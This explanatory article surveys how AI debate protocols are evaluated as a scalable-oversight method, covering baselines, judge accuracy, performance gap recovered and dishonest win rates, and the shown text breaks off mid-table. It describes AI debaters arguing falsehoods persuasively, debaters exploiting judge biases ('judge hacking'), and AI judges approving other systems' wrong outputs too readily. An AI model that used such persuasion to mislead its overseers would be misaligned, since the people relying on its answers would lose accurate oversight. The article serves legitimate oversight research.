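# How to measure whether AI debate protocols resist persuasive falsehood

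## What a debate protocol is and what it would mean to resist falsehood

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge picks a winner. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Debate is meant to lead the judge to the true answer even when one side argues skilfully for a false one.

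Debate addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI models. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, training will reward sounding true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). This is part of scalable oversight, the general problem of giving accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors.

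*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A protocol feature is any single part of those rules that can be changed, such as the number of rounds, a word limit, or a check on quotations.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game with five elements:

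1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an opponent will tend to expose a lying agent, and an agent that learns from many such games should learn to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical claim, which may be true for some judges and questions and false for others.

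"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of objection and reply until they reach a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to the choice.

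The formal argument for the method is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Let the judge be a fast algorithm H that returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. If one agent supplies an argument x for a question q, the judge can settle questions where some x makes H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means that some opening argument x succeeds against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle far more problems than it could alone, namely every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

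Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true number. She must also state a count for each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half again, and after about twenty splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice had started with the right total and stayed truthful, Bob would have had no wrong count to point out.

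Bob needs to know the true counts to do this, and finding them can take a lot of computation. The original framework assumed that the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore depends on the rules as well as on the judge.

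The proposed game doesn't require either agent to lie, but for experiments Irving and colleagues assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest agent beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would adopt it. Assigning roles is also practical when the debaters are human, since two people left to choose might both tell the truth.

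### One debate, from question to verdict

A widely used test comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It uses questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers kept questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds had. Each question has two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

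In one story, the narrator, Corrigan, meets Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from another planet and wants a job. Simplified, the question is whether Corrigan sees Gorb as a hero. Debater A has to defend "no" and Debater B "yes". Both debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. The debaters receive nearly identical instructions, which do not reveal whose answer is correct. Each plans in a private scratchpad, then writes an argument of at most 150 words without seeing the other's argument for that round.

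A opens by arguing that Corrigan suspects a swindle from the start, and quotes him: "I draw the line at getting bilked myself." A program compares the quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marks it as verified if the words match. Khan and his co-authors published this argument beside a placeholder opponent, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. In the second round, each debater looks for flaws in the other's case. B could quote Corrigan's remark that he "could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" and accuse A of leaving out Corrigan's admiration. In the third round, A could reply that the same sentence begins "I wasn't buying it". B's quotation would pass the check and still mislead, because the program checks only that the words are in the story, not their context, and leaves it to the opponent to catch the omission.

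After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words long, and picks an answer. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. An AI judge decides twice, with the debaters' positions in the transcript swapped the second time, because AI judges tend to favour one position. The experimenters consult the answer key only after the judge has decided. They call the debater who defended the correct answer honest and the other dishonest, regardless of what either model believes.

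### A gap in information and a gap in ability

Debate is meant for systems that surpass their judges, but in 2018 existing systems were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge, in place of better reasoning. Hiding the story from the judge creates this gap, so a capable judge can stand in for a weak one. The judge may even be the same model as the debaters.

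Fiction suits this purpose because the judge can rarely answer from general knowledge and so has to rely on the debaters. The rules must also keep the judge from seeing too much of the story. Michael and colleagues, who ran the earlier version with human debaters, limited quotations so that a round could reveal about 1.8 per cent of an average story. Their judges chose when to stop and lost points for each extra round, because a long enough debate could have revealed the whole text.

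A verified quotation supplies a passage the judge lacks, and the judge may then be able to interpret it as well as anyone. But a judge who lacks reasoning ability may already have all the relevant information and still be unable to evaluate it. For example, a judge who cannot follow a program gains nothing from proof that a line of code is quoted accurately. The debaters have to find a smaller question that the judge can settle, as Alice and Bob do with the primes, or a concrete test, such as an input on which the program fails. Success in debates about stories hidden from the judge may therefore show only that debaters are good at finding evidence.

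Later experiments have tried to create the ability gap directly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used some tasks in which an article was hidden from the judge, and mathematics, logic and science questions in which debaters and judge saw the same material. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge visible solutions to programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. They measured the gap by having each model work alone. On the puzzles, one debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 per cent and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used public benchmark rankings to choose Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and weaker models as judges, alongside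 human non-experts. They acknowledge that this measure is limited. A model may rank above another on benchmarks without reasoning better about the question under debate.

### Comparison protocols and other terms

A debate score means little unless it is compared with other scores. One comparison is direct answering, which Khan and colleagues call the naive baseline, where the judge chooses between the answers without any debater or consultant. Another is an expert judge who has the full source material, and whose accuracy serves as an estimate of the best attainable. The expert comparison is available only when the experimenters hide material from the ordinary judge. On a mathematics problem shown in full, the judge already has all the material.

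In consultancy, a single AI consultant argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for comparison with debate, as a worst-case version of RLHF in which the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

The experimenter can either tell a debater or consultant which answer to defend (assigned roles) or let it choose (open roles). Some protocols fall between the two, which matters when comparing studies. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it would have given unprompted, and the other must oppose that answer. Elasky and colleagues have one model propose a solution and let a second model, the critic, agree or disagree.

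In self-play, two copies of the same model debate each other, which keeps the debaters' general skill equal. Cross-play uses different models to compare how persuasive they are, measured by how often each gets the judge to pick its answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Best-of-N makes a debater stronger without training it. The model writes N arguments, and the experimenters keep the one that a second model rates most persuasive. The argument about Gorb quoted above was selected this way. In the published example, the rating model gave a verdict for A a probability of 99.98 per cent with that argument and 95.4 per cent with an alternative that mentioned Corrigan's appreciation of Gorb's cleverness (converted from the logarithms in Khan et al.). Whatever the reason for the lower rating, selecting for persuasiveness here meant dropping a detail that complicated the case.

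### Three claims about resisting falsehood

"This protocol resists persuasive falsehood" can mean three things: the judge is right more often with the protocol than without it, a debater does better arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, or both of these remain true as debaters grow stronger or train to win. People who want reliable verdicts today may need only the improvement in accuracy. Anyone who plans to reward models for winning debates needs arguing for the truth to be the better strategy, and to remain so as the models train and grow stronger.

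One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, using invented figures, suppose a judge answering alone is right on 90 out of 100 questions, but on only 80 after debates between two copies of one model with assigned roles. The honest debater has won 80 of the 100 debates, so arguing for the truth is the better way to win, but the judge would have done better without the debates. Now suppose the questions are 100 popular misconceptions, and the judge is right on 30 alone and 45 after debate. The protocol has helped the judge, but the dishonest debater still wins 55 times, so a model rewarded for winning should defend the misconception.

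Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Testing whether the protocol improves accuracy requires comparing the same judge's answers to the same questions with and without it. Testing whether it rewards honesty requires comparing how often the honest and dishonest sides win when the debaters are equally skilled, because a strong debater may beat a weak one from either side. A high average win rate for the honest side can also hide questions on which lying wins more often. For example, honest debaters could win 80 per cent of debates overall by winning 95 per cent on three quarters of the questions and 35 per cent on the rest. A model that could recognise the questions in that last quarter, and could choose its answer, would win more often by lying on them.

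Measuring debaters at a single level of skill can't show that the honest debater's advantage lasts as debaters improve. Stronger debaters may find better refutations, but they may also find falsehoods that are harder to refute, and experiments are needed to show which ability improves faster. The evidence has to come from debaters at several skill levels and, for the claim about training, from models that have been trained to win.

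### Prompted models and trained models

In a test with prompted models, researchers instruct an existing model to debate without changing the model itself. In debate training, two copies of a model debate, a judge names a winner, and a learning algorithm uses that verdict as a reward to make winning behaviour more likely. In the scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed, after many rounds the model can state its answer without a debate. Training has succeeded if those answers are true, and tests on prompted models cannot measure that directly.

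Kenton and colleagues describe their prompted tests as a proxy because debate's theoretical guarantees hold only once the debaters' training on the judge's signal has converged. Prompted models may also be poor liars, since developers have usually trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer would bring judge accuracy to 100 per cent and make the protocol useless.

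Training could remove that reluctance, but it could also teach debaters to exploit the judge's particular biases, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking. Early progress might not last, either. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents become honest and lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts winning by lying again.

In an intermediate use, a judge's verdict labels a stronger model's answer as correct or incorrect, and the label could later serve as a reward. Elasky and colleagues measure the accuracy of such labels but not the effects of training on them. Carro and colleagues cite three training studies, dated from 2024 to 2026, and regard preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

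## Judge accuracy and what it should be compared with

Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, is the most commonly reported measure in debate experiments. The meaning of a 76 per cent score depends on the baseline it is compared with.

### Calculating accuracy for debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues calculate accuracy from self-play debates, so the judge can't score well just by picking the stronger debater. They count an AI judge's verdicts on both orderings of each transcript, so 400 questions produce 800 verdicts.

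Consultancy needs an extra step, because a consultant defends only one answer. For model judges, the researchers run each question once with a consultant who defends the correct answer and once with a consultant who defends the incorrect one, then take the average:

accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy with a correct consultant + accuracy with an incorrect consultant)

A judge who believes every consultant scores 100 per cent when the consultant is honest and zero when the consultant is dishonest, which averages to 50 per cent. A judge who disbelieves every consultant also averages 50 per cent. To do better, a judge has to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

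Average accuracy does not show whether judges do better with honest or dishonest consultants. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 74 per cent of sessions with human consultants, but dishonest consultants deceived them 40 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 80 per cent of sessions, and they did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). GPT-4 probably argued so badly for wrong answers that the judges noticed.

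### Chance and direct answering

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. Accuracy above 50 per cent shows that the judge had some information about the answer, but not that the debate supplied it, since the judge may have known the answer already. The stories in the QuALITY tests come from Project Gutenberg, a public online library, so a model's training data may well include them.

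Direct answering, in which judges answer without seeing a debate, checks whether they already know the answers. Khan and colleagues found that model judges scored 48 per cent alone, about the same as guessing, so what they had learned in training didn't help them with these questions. The same judges scored 76 per cent after debates between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges scored 60 per cent alone and 88 per cent after debate.

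The human comparison is inexact because judges saw different questions in the two tests, 47 in the debate test and 24 in the direct-answering test. People remember a story once they have read a debate about it, so the researchers couldn't ask the same person the same question twice. The second batch may have been harder or easier, but accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86 and 92 per cent over several batches of questions and versions of the set-up. A difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points.

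Michael and colleagues had no direct-answering group. They asked each judge for a probability before the debate began, and in 91 per cent of debates it was between 45 and 55 per cent. Chance is therefore a reasonable substitute for direct answering on their questions.

The strength of direct answering as a baseline also depends on how the experimenters prompt the judge. In earlier trials on ten public benchmarks, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. They compared debate with the best of several single-model methods, including an immediate answer, an answer after five worked examples, and step-by-step reasoning. Debate did worse on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Comparing debate only with immediate answers would have meant using a weaker baseline wherever another method did better.

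### What an opponent adds

In debate, unlike in direct answering, the judge receives evidence from someone who has read the story, and an opponent challenges that evidence. Consultancy keeps the evidence but removes the opponent, so comparing it with debate shows what the opponent contributes. Both studies gave consultants twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that judges could not do better with debate simply because it gave them more text.

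| Judges and experts | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: model judges, AI experts | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, AI experts | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human experts | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 experts | not tested | 80% | 78% |

The human judges in the second row were 28 points more accurate with debate than when answering directly. A single consultant who was wrong half the time accounts for 18 of those points, so most of the gain came from hearing anything about the story. For model judges, a consultant accounts for only 6 of the 28 points, and most of the gain came from adding an opponent.

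Researchers read the sessions that human judges got wrong, and their findings help explain why an opponent is useful. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancies in Khan and colleagues' test, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In the earlier experiment with human consultants, the figure was 52 per cent. A judge has to guess what the consultant is leaving out and ask for it, but an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing evidence.

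A debate opponent who argues poorly may not improve the judge's accuracy. In 2023 tests with GPT-4 as the expert, judges were about as accurate with debate as with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

### Debate without a hidden text

These results all come from stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results hold more widely, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks the judge could not see the article, in five the judge and the debaters saw the same text, and one task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters and consultants, and four models of varying strength were used as judges.

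Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy on all the tasks, although the paper's main text and its appendix disagree about whether the lead on the image task is statistically significant. Against direct answering, the result depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, same text visible to all |
|---|---|---|
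| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and direct answering. For the tasks with visible text, the authors consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate helped slightly or not at all. The authors suspect that the usual training favours direct answering, because it includes far more question answering than debate judging.

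Debate would have looked successful everywhere if Kenton and colleagues had compared it only with consultancy. They call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant can score only 50 per cent. On the questions with visible text, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the correct answer 84 per cent of the time by itself. If it had been free to argue for the answer it preferred, the same judge would have scored 84 per cent. Assigning the wrong answer half the time therefore lowers this judge's score by 34 points, so debate can beat consultancy without being useful.

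There is still a good case for keeping consultancy as a baseline. Michael and colleagues chose the even split so that the judge would start from the same odds in consultancy as in debate, and they accept that a model trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time. They wanted to test what happens when a supervisor depends on a single expert who may be deceiving them, which direct answering can't test. Direct answering is also easy to beat when the judge can't see the text, because almost any honest quotation will help. Debate has to beat direct answering to support the claim that it improves a judge's verdicts, and it has to beat consultancy as well to support the claim that the improvement comes from argument between opponents.

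### The expert judge and the performance gap

On the tasks with a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found that every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the full article instead of relying on the debaters' selections from it. The gap between this expert-judge score and the score after debate shows how much accuracy a judge loses by seeing the debate instead of the full text. Khan and colleagues report 92.5 per cent accuracy for a model judge with the story, against 75.6 per cent after debate.

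They combine the two baselines in a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the distance between direct answering and the expert judge that a protocol covers:

PGR = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy with direct answering) ÷ (accuracy of the expert judge − accuracy with direct answering)

A protocol that adds nothing to direct answering has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the expert judge has a PGR of 1. With the published figures for model judges, the calculation is

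(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 = 0.62

Khan and colleagues themselves report a PGR of 60 per cent, for a set of 400 questions. The small discrepancy may come from mixing two sets of questions, since they tested model judges both on those 400 and on the 47 from the human test. Judging each question in both orders produces 800 verdicts for the larger set and 94 for the smaller. The 75.6 and 92.5 per cent figures fit the larger set, as 605 and 740 correct verdicts out of 800, but no whole number of correct verdicts out of 94 rounds to 75.6 per cent. The 48 per cent fits either set. A PGR of 60 per cent on the 400 questions would require a direct-answering score of about 50 per cent, so the 48 per cent may well come from the smaller set, unless the 60 per cent is only a round number.

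The mismatch hardly matters here because the gap is wide, at 44.5 points. An error of two points in the debate score changes the PGR by only 4.5 percentage points. But the formula divides by the gap, so the same error matters more when the gap is narrower. In an invented example, a judge scores 86 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the text. A debate score of 88 per cent gives a PGR of 50 per cent, but an error of two points would change that to zero or 100 per cent. If the judge scores the same with and without the text, the PGR is undefined.

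Uncertainty about the expert score causes similar trouble, even with a wider gap. Khan and colleagues didn't run an expert condition with people. They cite the 89 per cent that readers with unlimited time scored on QuALITY's hard questions, and expect a higher figure for their own, stricter selection. If 89 per cent is the best attainable score, human judges in debate recovered 97 per cent of the gap (28 of 29 points). If 100 per cent is attainable, they recovered 70 per cent (28 of 40). Michael and colleagues asked their debaters how many of the official answers were correct, and estimated a limit of 92.5 per cent for similarly chosen questions (the same as the model judge's score with the story, by coincidence). That limit would put the recovery at 86 per cent.

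PGR can also fall while accuracy stays the same. In Khan and colleagues' tests, accuracy in consultancy barely changed with more capable judges, but its PGR fell because those judges made much better use of the full story. Reports of PGR should therefore include the three accuracies used to calculate it.

### The judge's own answer before the debate

Researchers can also compare each judge's answers before and after a debate. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which each judge chose an answer and rated their confidence, then read a debate and chose again. This avoids the problem of the separate batches because the same person answers the same question both times. However, answering first may make people reluctant to change their minds, a risk avoided by using a separate group that answers without reading a debate.

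The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair said that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s either restricted an existing market, which is true, or supported exploratory research, which is false. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the false statement. The researchers balanced each condition so that about half the participants held a mistaken belief of this kind.

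Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and neither had a source text hidden from the judge. The 507 human participants were split across five conditions, and each judged one session. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a significant change. These percentages imply that the debate condition had 92 judges, with 38 right before and 53 after, and that consultancy had 80, with 41 right before and 39 after.

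The results should be read with some caution because the debate group began below chance, at 41 per cent. Its score would have drifted up towards 50 per cent if participants had merely guessed again. Participants in every condition read something between their two answers, so there was no direct check for this drift. Consultancy is only a partial check, because its participants began at 51 per cent and had less room to drift upwards.

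In another condition, the second question concerned a related topic that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 per cent before the debate to 58.4 per cent after it. The authors take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the final accuracy was not significantly above chance.

### Corrections and corruptions

Comparing judges' answers before and after a debate shows how many moved from wrong to right (corrections) and how many moved from right to wrong (corruptions). The change in accuracy is only the difference between these two counts. The 15 extra correct answers in the debate condition could come from 15 corrections and no corruptions, or from 35 corrections and 20 corruptions. In the second case, the false side would have persuaded more than half of the 38 initially correct judges to switch to the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues report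 that debate corrected far more false beliefs than it reversed true ones, which is closer to the first case.

The number of corruptions is the more revealing measure of whether a protocol resists persuasive falsehood, because each corruption is a case where a judge had the right answer and lost it. For a model judge, experimenters can also get these counts from direct answering if they compare its direct answer to each question with its answer under the protocol. For human judges, the same person has to answer each question twice.

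The split also shows why a debate might help one judge and harm another. Let r be the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and c the share of right answers that it corrupts. Then

accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − c) + (1 − accuracy before) × r

Suppose debate corrects half of a judge's wrong answers and makes a tenth of the right answers wrong (both rates are invented). A judge who starts at 40 per cent accuracy rises to 66 per cent, but one who starts at 90 per cent falls to 86. If r is the share of wrong answers corrected and c is the share of right answers made wrong, debate leaves accuracy unchanged for a judge who starts at r ÷ (r + c), or about 83 per cent in this example. Judges who start above that level lose accuracy, even though debate changes wrong answers at five times the rate of right ones.

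This bears on the results for model judges, most of which started high:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

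The two other small open models that Carro and colleagues tested also lost accuracy. The authors suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the larger models had probably learned the relevant facts in training. But a high starting score can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy and one improved while the other got worse. Gemma started lower than both and ended near chance. These judges must have differed in how often debate corrected or corrupted their answers.

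Claude Sonnet 4 is also an exception to the pattern of debate beating consultancy. It scored 76.6 per cent after consultancy, which is not significantly different from its score after debate.

To give model judges mistaken beliefs like those of the human participants, the researchers instructed some copies to hold the true general view of a topic and others the false one. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy then barely moved, from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent with debate and from 51.5 to 48 per cent with consultancy. Judged by accuracy alone, both protocols did almost nothing. Separating the copies gives a different picture:

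| Claude Sonnet 4's instructed belief | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

With consultancy, at least 17 per cent of answers from the copies with true beliefs changed from right to wrong, while at least 10 per cent from the copies with false beliefs changed from wrong to right. Debate tended to make the copies hold more firmly to their initial views. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as debate raised the accuracy of its copies with false beliefs from 4 to 20 per cent. The judge was told both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some copies may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second, which may have influenced these results.

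Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' answers. When they pooled human judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy was 45.8 per cent before debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Voting brought no significant gain for panels of model judges. When panels of seven judges drawn from different models conferred after the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 per cent to 64.3 per cent.

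An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, also recorded judges' beliefs first and compared human and model judges who began with mainstream views with those who began with sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy in that study, and that model judges with an assigned persona did better than both people and models without one. In the 2026 experiment, models with instructed beliefs were about as accurate as people. That experiment also limited each participant to one debate, so that reading one could not affect how they judged the next. People's accuracy rose more in the 2026 experiment than in the earlier one, but they also began with fewer right answers, so debate had more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to overturn.

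## The dishonest debater's win rate and the direction of the judge's errors

The dishonest win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the dishonest debater's answer. In the usual experimental design, it gives the same information as judge accuracy, although it looks like the most direct measure of whether a protocol resists falsehood.

### When the win rate repeats accuracy

Suppose the experimenters assign the roles, exactly one of the two answers is true, and the judge has to choose. A correct verdict is then a win for the honest debater, and an incorrect verdict is a win for the dishonest one. There are no other outcomes, so

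dishonest win rate = 1 − judge accuracy

In Khan and colleagues' test, model judges were right after 76 per cent of debates, so the dishonest debater won the other 24 per cent. A protocol feature that raises accuracy by five points therefore also lowers the dishonest win rate by five points, so reporting the second change adds no evidence that the feature works.

The two measures diverge when the debaters differ in skill, some verdicts are missing, or a model chooses which answer to defend.

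### Debaters of unequal skill

In a hypothetical cross-play experiment, a strong model debates a weak one 200 times and defends the true answer in half of the debates. It wins 95 of its 100 honest debates and 60 of its 100 dishonest ones. The judge is right in 95 + 40 = 135 debates, or 67.5 per cent, and the dishonest side wins the other 32.5 per cent. The dishonest win rate equals the judge's error rate across all 200 debates, but not for either model separately. The strong model wins 60 per cent of its dishonest debates, and the weak model wins 5 per cent.

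The strong model wins 60 per cent of the time when it argues for the falsehood and 95 per cent when it defends the truth, so its dishonest win rate here reflects its skill. In self-play, a dishonest win rate of 60 per cent would mean that falsehood had the advantage. The model's dishonest win rate is therefore hard to interpret without its honest win rate against the same opponent.

Accuracy in cross-play also depends on how often each model defends the truth. If the strong model had defended the truth in 150 of the 200 debates, the same win rates would have given an accuracy of about 81 per cent. Experimenters therefore need each model to defend both sides equally often before they compare protocols.

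### Missing verdicts

A judge may decline to choose, or give an answer that the experimenters' software can't read. Suppose that in 100 debates the judge picks the honest debater 70 times, the dishonest debater 17 times and neither 13 times. If the experimenters count missing verdicts as errors, accuracy is 70 per cent and the dishonest win rate is 17 per cent. If they leave those debates out, the figures are about 80 and 20 per cent. A judge who always abstained would have a dishonest win rate of zero, so experimenters should report the abstention rate alongside the win rate.

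Missing verdicts are usually rare, but a small change to the set-up can make them common. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, failed to answer after debates on three tasks when they added six worked examples to its instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave one judge, gpt-oss-20B, a simpler prompt, the share of readable verdicts after debate fell from over 99 to 87 per cent. The judge's score also fell, which they think is at least partly due to the unreadable verdicts.

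### Open roles, where most answers are right

With open roles, a capable AI usually defends the right answer. "Dishonest win rate" could then mean either the share of all questions on which a wrong answer wins or the share of the AI's wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the two can differ greatly.

In Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant. It chose the correct answer on 88 per cent of questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of those with visible text and 71 per cent of those with images. A judge who accepted all its choices would score 88 per cent on the hidden-article questions, and wrong answers would win on only 12 per cent of them, even though the judge would have accepted every wrong answer the AI chose.

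The researchers built their open-role test from sessions they had already run with assigned roles. For open consultancy, they kept the session in which Gemini had defended the answer it gave when asked directly, with the article if there was one. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist.

They then split the judge's accuracy by whether the AI had chosen correctly:

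- **When the consultant chose the correct answer,** judges in open consultancy were highly accurate. Judges in open debate did somewhat worse when the protagonist was right.
- **When the consultant chose the wrong answer,** judges in consultancy did badly, because they tended to believe it anyway. Judges in debate did much better when the protagonist was wrong.

An opponent helps the judge most when the protagonist is wrong, because the opponent is then defending the truth. When the protagonist is right, the opponent has to argue for a falsehood and sometimes persuades the judge. The resulting drop in the judge's accuracy is therefore a measure of how persuasive falsehoods are.

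Overall accuracy can hide this trade-off. If p is the share of questions on which the AI chose correctly, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

If the AI is right on 88 per cent of questions, debate has to raise the judge's accuracy on the AI's wrong choices by more than seven points to make up for each point it loses on the right ones. If the AI is right on 71 per cent, debate needs to gain about two and a half points. In an invented example, a judge in consultancy is right 95 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong, while in debate the figures are 88 and 55 per cent. Debate therefore cuts the share of wrong choices that the judge accepts from 80 to 45 per cent. Yet overall accuracy falls from 86 to 84 per cent if the AI is right on 88 per cent of questions, and rises from 73 to 78 per cent if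 it is right on 71 per cent.

Kenton and colleagues found higher overall accuracy with open consultancy than with debate on the hidden-article questions. On the other tasks, their strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate, because training will amplify the stronger model's mistakes if the training signal doesn't catch them.

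The questions on which the AI chooses a wrong answer in this test may also be harder than average. Judges in consultancy were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it one. The paper's suggested explanation is that consultants choose wrong answers on harder questions, while experimenters assign them regardless of difficulty. Assigned roles may therefore make a judge look better at catching falsehood than it would be on the questions a capable AI gets wrong.

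### Agreement bias

The same readiness to accept wrong answers appears outside debate. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models evaluating the behaviour of other AI systems tend to approve of it too readily, and calls this agreement bias. The bias appeared across the models studied and persisted when they used more computation to reach a verdict.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measures a similar bias in AI judges that assessed feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96 per cent of valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of invalid feedback. If nine in ten items were valid, a judge that recognised exactly 96 per cent of valid and 25 per cent of invalid feedback would still be 89 per cent accurate. Letting a minority of judges veto an item reduced the bias more than majority voting, but the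 individual judges' weakness at spotting invalid feedback still limited the result.

### A critic that may agree

Kenton and colleagues suggested a version of open debate in which both debaters could choose the same answer. Elasky and colleagues ran a similar protocol in 2026. The critic first declares whether it agrees with the proposer's solution. Both then speak in two rounds, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison protocol, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In a third condition, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The solutions are the same in all three conditions.

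Their preprint covers 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solution must match the target grid exactly. Each debater and its judge came from the same model family. The paper gives each kind of error as a share of all solutions. The rates below are recalculated as shares of the wrong solutions or of the right ones. For example, Gemini's proposer was wrong on 45 of the 120 puzzles, and the judge accepted 22 of those solutions after consultancy and 10 after debate.

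| Debater and judge | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy → debate | Right solutions rejected: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
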